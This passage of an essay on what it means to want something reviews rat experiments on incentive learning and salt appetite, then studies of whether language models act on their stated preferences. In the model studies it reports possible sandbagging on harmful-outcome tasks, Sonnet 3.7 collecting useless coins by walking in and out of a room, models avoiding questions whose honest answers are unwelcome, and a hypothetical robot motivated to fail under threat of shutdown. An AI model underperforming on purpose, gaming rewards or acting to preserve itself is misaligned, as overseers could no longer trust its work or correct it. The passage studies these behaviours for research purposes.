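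Dickinson and Balleine call this process incentive learning. Unlike the robot under threat of shutdown, which simply had a value for staying on, a rat apparently has to eat a food in a given state to learn what that food is worth to it in that state. Until then, the rat acts on the food's earlier value. In this case, consequences the rat has experienced help to set the value of a goal.

When illness puts an animal off a food, the animal may not learn this until it encounters the food again. Dickinson once ate a watermelon in Sicily, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find another watermelon. He felt nothing wrong until he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had developed the aversion overnight but only discovered it when he encountered watermelon again.

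Such an aversion could be explained in two ways. The taste may have become a warning, so that the animal avoids the food because it expects to be ill. That would be a derived want of the kind the conversion argument describes, based on a want to avoid illness. Or the food itself may have become disgusting. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how Balleine and Dickinson tested these explanations. Thirsty rats pressed for sucrose in a single session and then had one injection of lithium chloride. If sucrose had become a warning, the rats should have pressed less at the next test whether or not they had tasted it again, but only those that had tasted it again did so.

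This suggests that illness made the rats dislike sucrose for its own sake, without their having to reason that sucrose leads to illness. Under the conversion argument, a creature that already has wants can acquire new final wants, so this isn't a counterexample. But it shows that a bad consequence can change what an animal wants without the animal having to predict that consequence.

Robert Rescorla then found that rats pressed a lever less after a single illness, even without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues think this happened because the action was closer to the food. In Rescorla's apparatus the rats could reach the food directly, whereas in Balleine's they had to push open a flap after pressing the lever. Balleine had already noticed that rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap to get the food.

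To test this, Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sucrose as the reward, eight rats had the injection immediately and eight had it six hours later, which is too late to put a rat off the taste. The next day, with no sucrose available, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action less. In a further experiment, all the rats had the injection immediately and half then tasted sucrose again, which reduced the first action but did not affect the second. Actions just before a meal seem to respond at once to a change in its value, while earlier actions seem to change only after the animal has tasted the food again.

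Incentive learning also casts doubt on some apparent habits. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats with much more practice at the lever kept pressing when full, even after they had eaten pellets in that state. They did so because they had eaten so many pellets while hungry, not because they had pressed so many times. After eating more pellets while full, they too pressed less, so their apparent habit was at least partly a value that had become hard to revise.

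### Rats that had never liked salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) found that a rat can want something that has always tasted horrible to it. This shouldn't be possible if rats must taste food to learn its value.

Researchers fitted twelve rats with tubes that squirted liquid into the mouth. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound before each squirt of salt water, which was about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats didn't have to press the levers to get the liquid. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

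Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that produce the brain signals of severe salt shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever came out again, without any salt water. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever.

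The rats did not taste the salt water again until after this. When they did, they licked their lips and paws, as rats do for sweet things, about forty times as much as before and showed less than half as much disgust. That night they drank an average of 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong salt water since the day of the test.

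The experiment used only twelve rats, but the change was large and nearly all of them showed it. Robinson and Berridge admit that the rats may have found it easier to treat one lever as attractive because they already nibbled another. This can't be the whole explanation, because the third lever did not become more attractive. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* supports the claim about taste. Salt normally made rats lick less and reduced the activity of their dopamine neurons, which are brain cells involved in motivation. After salt depletion, rats licked vigorously and these neurons responded more strongly to salt than they had to sugar.

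Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with a common view in addiction research, on which people crave a drug or food today because of how rewarding it was yesterday. The rats had no rewarding experience of intense salt to draw on. They describe the change with a formula, which, if we leave out later events, is

V = r + log κ.

V is how strongly the lever attracts the rat now, r is the value the rat learned for the lever, and κ (kappa) depends on the current state of the rat's body and brain. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so V equals r. Suppose r is −2 and salt shortage raises κ to 55. The natural logarithm of 55 is about 4, so V becomes about −2 + 4 = 2, and the rat approaches the lever.

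Dayan and Berridge point out that the formula describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it. The formula also needs something to restrict it to the salt lever. If 4 had been added to every value, the third lever would have gone from 0 to 4 and the rats would have nibbled that too. To single out the salt lever, the rats must have remembered that it went with the taste of salt, not just that it was bad, and this memory must have interacted with their new need.

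### Being drawn and making a plan

Nibbling the lever didn't get the rats any salt, since the metal wasn't salty and pressing it had never produced anything. Berridge calls the pull of such a cue incentive salience, or "wanting" in quotation marks. It differs from wanting something and working out how to get it. For example, someone who smells fresh bread and finds herself looking in the baker's window is responding to a cue, while someone who looks up the baker's opening hours is planning how to get bread.

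The nibbling alone doesn't meet the stricter action-based theory's standard for wanting salt. Rats that press a lever for food, and press less when the food is spoiled, come much closer to the theory's standard for wanting. Drugs also affect the two processes differently. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues gave rats a dopamine-blocking drug, and cues no longer made them work harder for a reward. Dayan and Berridge report that rats on such drugs can still learn what a food is worth by tasting it.

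The division isn't exact. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier experiments in which rats newly short of salt had to taste it in that state before they would take the actions that used to produce it. But they also mention one in which rats short of salt immediately pressed more on a lever that had delivered it. They point out that such a lever is a cue for salt as well as a means of getting it, so it could attract the rat as their own lever did.

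Dayan and Berridge discuss another explanation, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005. Perhaps the brain's planning system registers that the food's value has changed, but in an unfamiliar state its estimate of the change is uncertain. If the brain follows whichever system has the more certain estimate, habit will control behavior until the rat tastes the food and removes the doubt. On this view, tasting only makes the rat confident enough to act on a value it already had.

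*Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* emphasises timing. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt water came the instant it withdrew. In the other experiments, the rat had to press, walk to the food and open the flap. The post proposes that inherited circuits deep in the brain contain rules such as "if short of salt, salt is good", and that these circuits respond to predictions of what is about to happen, such as a salty taste in the mouth. Such predictions fade quickly with delay and distraction. On this account, a rat about to press a lever may know that sugar water will follow, and may have an inherited rule that drinking is good when thirsty, but the knowledge doesn't trigger the rule. This fits Balleine's results with the flap and an older finding, cited by Dayan and Berridge, that rats can still change their response to learned cues for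 salt after surgeons have removed the outer layer of the brain.

### Where the value comes from

Although the experiments differ, experience and the body play similar roles in them. The rats learned from experience that a certain lever went with the taste of salt, or that sugar water is good when one is thirsty, but the shortage of salt and the thirst came from their bodies. Similarly, the set point in the homeostatic model of reward doesn't come from experience.

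This partly supports the conversion argument. Consequences the rats experienced attached an existing need to something new, or detached it, as the argument would suggest. Even the illness that put them off sucrose worked only because a rat's body reacts to poisoning by making it dislike what it has just eaten.

But in the salt experiment the need itself was new. Before the injection the rats were disposed to get away from intense salt, so it stretches the idea of a want too far to say they had always wanted salt on the condition that they were short of it. They had the machinery for acquiring the want but didn't yet have the want, just as a person who would love her children if she had any doesn't yet have that love. The injection therefore produced a want that didn't derive from an earlier one. The want didn't come from a foreseen consequence, or from past reward, since the rats' experience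 of the salt water had all been bad.

In this case, the chain of wants ends in a circuit that responds to a shortage. The circuit presumably evolved by natural selection, because a lack of salt can kill. The want would then have the same kind of origin as the hunger of Dretske's birds. The experiment fits that explanation but can't confirm it, because the animals already had the circuit when it began.

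Bodily needs don't account for everything animals want, either. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, mention monkeys that spent long periods solving puzzles for no reward, and people who do Sudoku. Liljeholm describes a study in which people chose between gambling rooms. Their choices fitted a model in which they valued both money and having options that led to different results. Control is useful to a creature whose needs keep changing, so selection may have favoured a taste for it. But the people in the study weren't short of anything the way the rats were short of salt.

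Molinaro and Collins report that people can also instantly attach value to a neutral thing they have never encountered, and then learn from getting it, if it fits a goal they already have. Children on a treasure hunt who are told that blue tokens win will start looking for them straight away. This is conversion in its plainest form, because the tokens have no value to a child who doesn't care about winning.

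### What rats can't settle

These experiments don't tell us what wanting is, because the experimenters had to decide what to measure. Dickinson tests whether a representation of an outcome's value helps to guide action. Supporters of the action-based theory will say that a rat that passes has a desire. Smithies, who ties desire to feeling, would ask whether the rat felt attracted to the food, and lever presses don't show that. In the salt experiment, over 80 per cent of the rats licked their lips or paws at the salt lever before they had tasted salt in their new state. If these movements express pleasure, the rats' feelings and behaviour changed together, so the result fits both theories.

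The test can also fail when the animal has no control over which outcome it gets, whatever it wants. Liljeholm compares environments that offer equally good things but different amounts of control. Suppose that in one box a lever brings food and a chain brings water, while in another box each brings food half the time and water half the time. To a rat that is equally hungry and thirsty, all four actions are worth the same. After a large meal, the rat in the first box can switch to the chain to get water. The rat in the second box has no reason to switch, however much it wants water, so if it carried on as before, an experimenter couldn't tell whether it was acting from habit.

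The results from rats also don't carry over to machines built in other ways. A rat whose state has changed may need to taste the food in that new state because different parts of its brain hold different pieces of the relevant information. The parcel planner has no such division. It passes the devaluation test more cleanly than any rat, although it has no bodily needs and has never experienced a parcel as good or bad. Anyone who denies that it wants anything must be relying on something this test doesn't measure.

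## Experiments on whether language models act on their preferences

Language models will answer questions about their preferences, but their answers may be unrelated to the rest of their behaviour, as the parcel robot's answers were to its unplugged arm. Several groups of researchers have tested this by measuring a model's preferences in one setting and looking for their effects in another.

### From choices to a scale

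Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with a method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They describe two outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas and saving one cockroach, and ask the model which it prefers. They do this for many pairs, and often ask about the same pair several times because a model's answers can vary. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), for example, uses data from ten trials on each of the 10,296 possible pairs of 144 scenarios. If the model picks one scenario over the other in eight of the ten trials, its estimated probability of picking that scenario is 0.8.

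The next step is to place all the outcomes on one scale. The statistical method, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ. It treats the language model as if, at every question, it drew a utility for each outcome from a bell curve and picked the outcome with the higher draw. The probability that it picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ),

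where Φ is the standard function that turns a distance along a bell curve into a probability. Suppose every spread is 1. If the model picks x over y 80 per cent of the time, x must be about 1.19 above y. If it also picks y over z 80 per cent of the time, x is 2.38 above z, and the model should pick x over z about 95 per cent of the time. If it usually picks z instead, a single scale describes its choices badly.

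A program adjusts the averages and spreads until the predictions match the choices as closely as possible. To ask fewer questions, Mazeika and colleagues concentrate on pairs whose utilities look close and on outcomes that the model has seldom compared. Researchers can then test the scale on pairs they left out of the fitting. When Zhou and Ackerman did this with seven models, the scales predicted 94.4 per cent of the left-out choices on average, and 88.9 per cent in the worst case. The models also almost always ranked saving more people of one nationality or religion above saving fewer.

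The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Zhou and Ackerman set the average utility in each group of outcomes to zero, which gave the rescue of one person from Russia a score of −1.66 for DeepSeek V3.2. The negative score means that the model usually picked other outcomes instead, not that it would rather let the person die. In the shutdown threat calculation, by contrast, a value below zero gave the robot a motive to fail.

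As with the parcel robot, a consistent ranking doesn't show that the model wants anything. A language model has learnt from text how people compare outcomes. It may rank saving pandas above saving cockroaches in much the same way as it ranks Paris above Lyon in size.

### A prize for the best essay

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model would do better work for an outcome it ranked highly. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and four writing tasks: persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English.

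The researchers first measured which policies each model preferred and which animals and people it would rather save, comparing people by country and by religion. The rankings were mostly what one would expect, with humans above elephants and elephants above cockroaches. But according to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, the models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians.

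The models then entered a competition. In one case, a model had to write an essay arguing that cities should expand their bike lanes at the expense of street parking. According to the prompt, the judges would see only the essay, and if they chose it as the best, a sponsor would fund a certain intervention. The two versions of the prompt differed only in whether this intervention came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models, which did not know about the sponsor, then compared the two essays in both orders.

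The sponsor's promise is a foreseen consequence, like the manager's threat to switch off the parcel robot. No sponsor existed, nothing happened to a model that lost, and Zhou and Ackerman didn't train the models on the results. So the experiment tests sensitivity to effects only in the limited sense of whether a consequence described in the prompt affects the model's work. It doesn't test stakes or selection by consequences.

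The judges compared 8,400 pairs of texts and agreed on a winner in 3,865 of them. Excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time on average, which is close to chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

This would mean little if the models always wrote equally well, or if the judges couldn't tell good writing from bad. Zhou and Ackerman therefore made three more comparisons with the same tasks. In one, both versions offered funding for a children's hospital, but one ended by urging the model to make the greatest effort it could. In another, they told the model either that it was a "world-class" writer or that it was a "skilled" one. In the last, they compared a harmful outcome, such as research on bioweapons that target ethnic groups, with a competition that had no sponsor. (Some models refused to write for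 the harmful outcomes, and Zhou and Ackerman left those cases out.)

| Comparison | Wins for the first version | 95% interval | Text features that moved the judges' way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 52.5% |
| Exhortation against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 88.1% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 66.1% |
| Harmful outcome against none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | 40.7% |

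For the last column, Zhou and Ackerman measured 59 features of the texts themselves, such as length, the use of rare words, and how deeply an essay argued its case (as rated by another language model), and counted how many changed in the direction the judges favoured. Exhortation made the essays 17 words longer on average and the failure reports 66 words longer, with more rare words in both. It also deepened the essays' arguments and made the translations read more fluently. For harmful outcomes, the essays were 15 words shorter. A preferred outcome made the essays 0.3 words longer and the failure reports 1.6 words longer, and it had no reliable effect on any feature once Zhou and Ackerman corrected for the number they had tested.

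Even if a preferred outcome motivated the models only weakly, its effect should grow with the difference in utility between the two outcomes. The slope of the win rate against this utility gap was 0.0040 (95 per cent interval −0.0123 to 0.0203), so there was no clear trend. In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between models, tasks and kinds of outcome, the estimated rise was 0.7 percentage points per unit of utility (interval −1.8 to 3.2). The gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23, so a rise at the top of that interval would add about 12 points between the smallest gap and the largest. A moderate effect at the largest gaps is therefore still possible, but the overall win rate of 51.2 per cent makes a moderate effect in general unlikely.

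The 10 per cent of pairs with the largest gaps did have a win rate of 57.3 per cent. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes this result entirely to the policies, and says the models did worse work for policies they ranked low rather than better work for those they ranked high. The lowest-ranked policies included a total ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty, so the models may have reacted to these as they did to the harmful outcomes.

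### Ceilings, disbelief and people

The models might have been doing their best already. This seems true of some standard tests, since exhortation didn't improve the models' scores on difficult science questions, competition mathematics or programming problems. Models also solved about as many programming problems for a preferred outcome (57.7 per cent) as for a dispreferred one (59.5 per cent), but this is not very informative if they had no room to improve. The writing tasks did leave room for improvement, because exhortation easily beat the plain prompt about the children's hospital. Preferred outcomes beat that prompt only 48.6 per cent of the time. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't help either.

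Another possibility is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. A reader of the post suggested this, and the reply gave two reasons for doubting it. First, harmful outcomes described in the same kind of prompt did affect the writing. Second, when the models reasoned before answering, they seldom expressed suspicion in that reasoning and much more often took the scenario at face value. The first reason is weaker, because a model could write worse after reading about bioweapons without believing that anyone would build them, just as a person can lose her appetite at the sight of an obviously fake severed finger.

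This also makes it hard to tell how the harmful outcomes affected the models. Zhou and Ackerman think the models may have been sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. If so, a foreseen consequence did motivate them, because they were trying to prevent harm by losing. But training to avoid dangerous subjects could also make a model write more briefly whenever such a subject comes up. One could test between these explanations by telling the model that the sponsor will fund the weapons whoever wins. A model that writes badly to prevent harm would then have no reason to do so, while one that reacts to the word "bioweapons" should write just as badly as before.

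Exhortation also isn't an ideal comparison. It shows that the models can write better and that the judges notice, but developers train these models to follow instructions, and "try harder" is an instruction. If the models have any final want, the best candidate may be doing what the prompt asks, and the prompts about pandas and cockroaches asked for the same essay. The conversion argument would then predict the result, because a promised outcome gives the model no new reason to write well if it matters only on a scale unconnected to what moves the model.

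The most serious gap is that no people took the test. Someone who cares a lot about pandas might still write the same essay on bike lanes for 60 pandas as for one cockroach, particularly if she always tries to write well. If people also scored about 51 per cent, we would learn very little from the result about what language models lack. Another reader of the post asked about this and was told that a human comparison would be useful but was beyond the project's budget. Adams and Dickinson had already shown with rats that an animal that wants food can work less for a particular food after it has been spoiled, but there is no comparable evidence that the promise of pandas improves essays.

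Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most capable models, because of the cost. Even if their result holds for every model, the rankings could do harm without motivating a model to do anything. For example, if a hospital asked a model which of two patients to treat first, the answer would come directly from the model's ranking. Slama, Souly and colleagues found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, but that preferences had mixed or no effect on how well the models performed tasks.

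### Asking models how motivated they are

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate out of 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. The models gave low ratings to repetitive tasks such as counting to a billion and higher ones to tasks such as explaining computer code. When asked again, the models gave similar ratings, with an average correlation of 0.88.

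The models then attempted the tasks, and GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own. The correlation between reported motivation and grades ranged from 0.33 to 0.41, depending on when and how Nahum and colleagues asked about motivation. Ratings given before the task had the 0.33 correlation, which accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in grades. The 0.41 correlation was for ratings given afterwards, when the model could see its answer and could have judged its motivation from that.

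Even the lower figure might not reflect motivation. The list included 169 tasks that call for physical action and 70 that a model ought to refuse, so models could predict that they would do badly at some of them. Their reported motivation was also closely correlated with their confidence (0.78). When a reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* mentioned this study, the reply was that a model's rating of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will do.

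The ratings may also repeat what people have written about their own motives. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people to estimate how motivated either a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do some of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated slightly more with the estimates for a person (0.47) than with those for an AI system (0.39). For instance, the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which participants expected of humans but not of AI systems.

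Choices between tasks are more interesting evidence. In a separate session, Nahum and colleagues showed each model two tasks and told it to choose one and do it, but stopped it once it had chosen. The chosen tasks had ratings about 12 points higher on average than the rejected ones. However, the chosen task had the higher rating in only 57.6 per cent of cases, though tied ratings may partly explain why this figure is low.

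Adding a sentence about one of the tasks changed how often the models chose it. With no addition, they chose a given task half the time. They chose it 81.1 per cent of the time if the prompt promised $1,000 for completing it, 62.1 per cent if the prompt mentioned a punishment, and 12.5 per cent if the prompt claimed that the task was probably too hard and that effort would make no difference.

The models behind these averages differed in odd ways. GPT-4o chose the task with the punishment slightly less than half the time, while GPT-4o Mini chose it about three times in four. It makes sense to avoid the task if the punishment is for doing it badly, but to choose it if the punishment is for not doing it. The models may want money, though it is unclear what they would do with $1,000. They may also have learnt that people in texts usually pick whichever of two tasks has a large reward attached.

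Money and punishment didn't reliably improve the models' work. Some models tried harder or did slightly better with some of the encouraging prompts. Threatening a loss of money had more effect than promising a gain in every model except Llama 3.1. The discouraging prompts had more consistent effects, with shorter and worse answers from all five models. But one of these prompts included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try hard.

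The two studies reached different conclusions partly because they varied different things. For most of their results, Nahum and colleagues varied the task, while Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and varied the outcome. Differences in performance between tasks may come from the tasks themselves, so testing whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers requires changing the outcome while keeping the task the same. Nahum and colleagues did vary the outcome in their money prompt, but they compared $1,000 with nothing and hadn't measured how much each model valued $1,000. Both studies tested consequences that the models could foresee from the prompt. Neither gave the models a history of rewards for their choices, and no model gained or lost anything.

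### Rooms, letters and coins

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave models tasks that went beyond answering a single prompt. They first asked three of Anthropic's Claude models three questions about what they would like to discuss, repeating each question 100 times. When asked what they would most like to discuss, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mentioned consciousness and understanding more than almost anything else, while the older Sonnet 3.7 tended to mention AI and creativity.

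Each model then explored a simulated building with four rooms off a hallway. One room contained letters on the model's favourite topics. The others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks such as making lists, and criticism of the model. The model first took a tour in which it saw the opening words of every letter. It could then enter any room and read any letter, and it replied to each one it read. Every model had ten sessions in each of three conditions.

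In the first condition, the model could move between rooms for free. In the second, it learned after four letters that it had 200 coins and that entering a room now cost 20 coins for the favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the third, it started with no coins and earned them by entering rooms, with 2 for the favourite topics and 20 for criticism.

| Share of letters read that were on favourite topics | Free | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
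|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

A model that picked letters at random would read about 25 per cent from each room. So when moving about was free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 acted on the interests they had reported, but Sonnet 3.7 hardly did. When entry earned coins, Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 letters of criticism and 2.5 on its favourite topics, while Sonnet 3.7 read 5.8 and 2.3. Opus 4 still read slightly more on its favourite topics, 3.6 letters against 3.3 of criticism.

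This experiment tests sensitivity to effects better than the sponsor's promise does, because entering a room really changed what the model could read next. It still involves no selection, and probably no stakes, unless hostile letters can harm a model. Researchers could improve the test by moving the letters to different rooms halfway through and letting the model discover the change. A model that followed its favourite letters to the new room would resemble the robot that changes its pushes when someone swaps the chutes.

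The results with coins are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold difference in price should have driven visits to the expensive room close to zero, so even 25 per cent suggests a strong preference. But people avoid high prices because they have other uses for their money, and these coins had no other use. The models usually finished the cost condition with more than half of their 200 coins unspent. A model also had to pay only once to read every letter in a room, though Sonnet 4 often failed to grasp this. The shares in the table include the four letters that each model read before the prices or rewards began. Those four were over a third of the letters Opus 4 read in a typical session with rewards.

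Some models pursued the coins anyway. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, mostly by walking in and out of the room with the criticism long after it had stopped reading letters. Nobody had told it that the coins had any use. It may have learnt from games and stories that coins are for collecting. If so, a few words in a system message were enough to make it pursue something unrelated to the preferences it had reported. Opus 4 did something similar in a few sessions, but in one it stopped in the hallway and wrote that it should resist collecting coins.

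Tagliabue and Dung, who wanted to know whether satisfied preferences could serve as a measure of welfare, also gave the models a questionnaire about topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. Possible scores run from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 with the plain questions and 204 when it had to put its answers in a code block. Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 210 to 253 when it first read an unrelated conversation between two people on a park bench. The answers were fairly coherent within each version of the prompt, but it is hard to say which version's answers, if any, reflect how the model regards itself.

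### Choosing a task and then having to do it

More recent models also make consistent choices about what to work on. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to do the one it chose. In one experiment, each model chose between doing a task a set number of times and doing it twice as many times. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models, although the trend is weaker without Google's Gemini models.

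In another experiment, Wang and colleagues let models write about whatever they liked, then composed questions that those texts would answer. Nearly every model preferred answering these questions to answering real ones from the website Quora. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, since training doesn't obviously explain them. For instance, developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, which wouldn't obviously teach models to avoid them.

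Because the models had to do the tasks they chose, Wang and colleagues compare their design to economics experiments that pay people according to their choices, which gives people a reason to choose honestly. Here the task replaces the money, but like the threat of shutdown, it gives a model a reason only if the model already cares about it. The design can therefore help reveal a model's preferences, but it can't explain where they come from.

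It also doesn't establish that a model chooses the short task to get less tedious work. The model may simply tend to name the shorter option. Researchers could test this by telling it that it will have to do whichever task it does *not* choose. A model that wants to avoid tedium should then choose the longer list of temperatures, while one that simply tends to name the shorter list will still do so and have to do twice the work.

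Models' preferences in one kind of choice don't always carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to one-off questions about dividing benefits with their moves in strategic games. The models gave more weight to the other player's payoff and to the environment in their answers than in their moves.

*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a finding that goes against Zhou and Ackerman's result. When a model's work on an extended task leads to a donation, how long the model persists depends on who will receive the money. Persistence may reveal weak motives better than essay quality does, because a model that has to keep deciding whether to carry on has more chances to act on a preference than one that writes 300 words in one go. But the name of a favoured charity could also keep a model working without any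 thought of what the money will do. If the model works just as long when the charity will get the donation anyway, it isn't working to bring the donation about.
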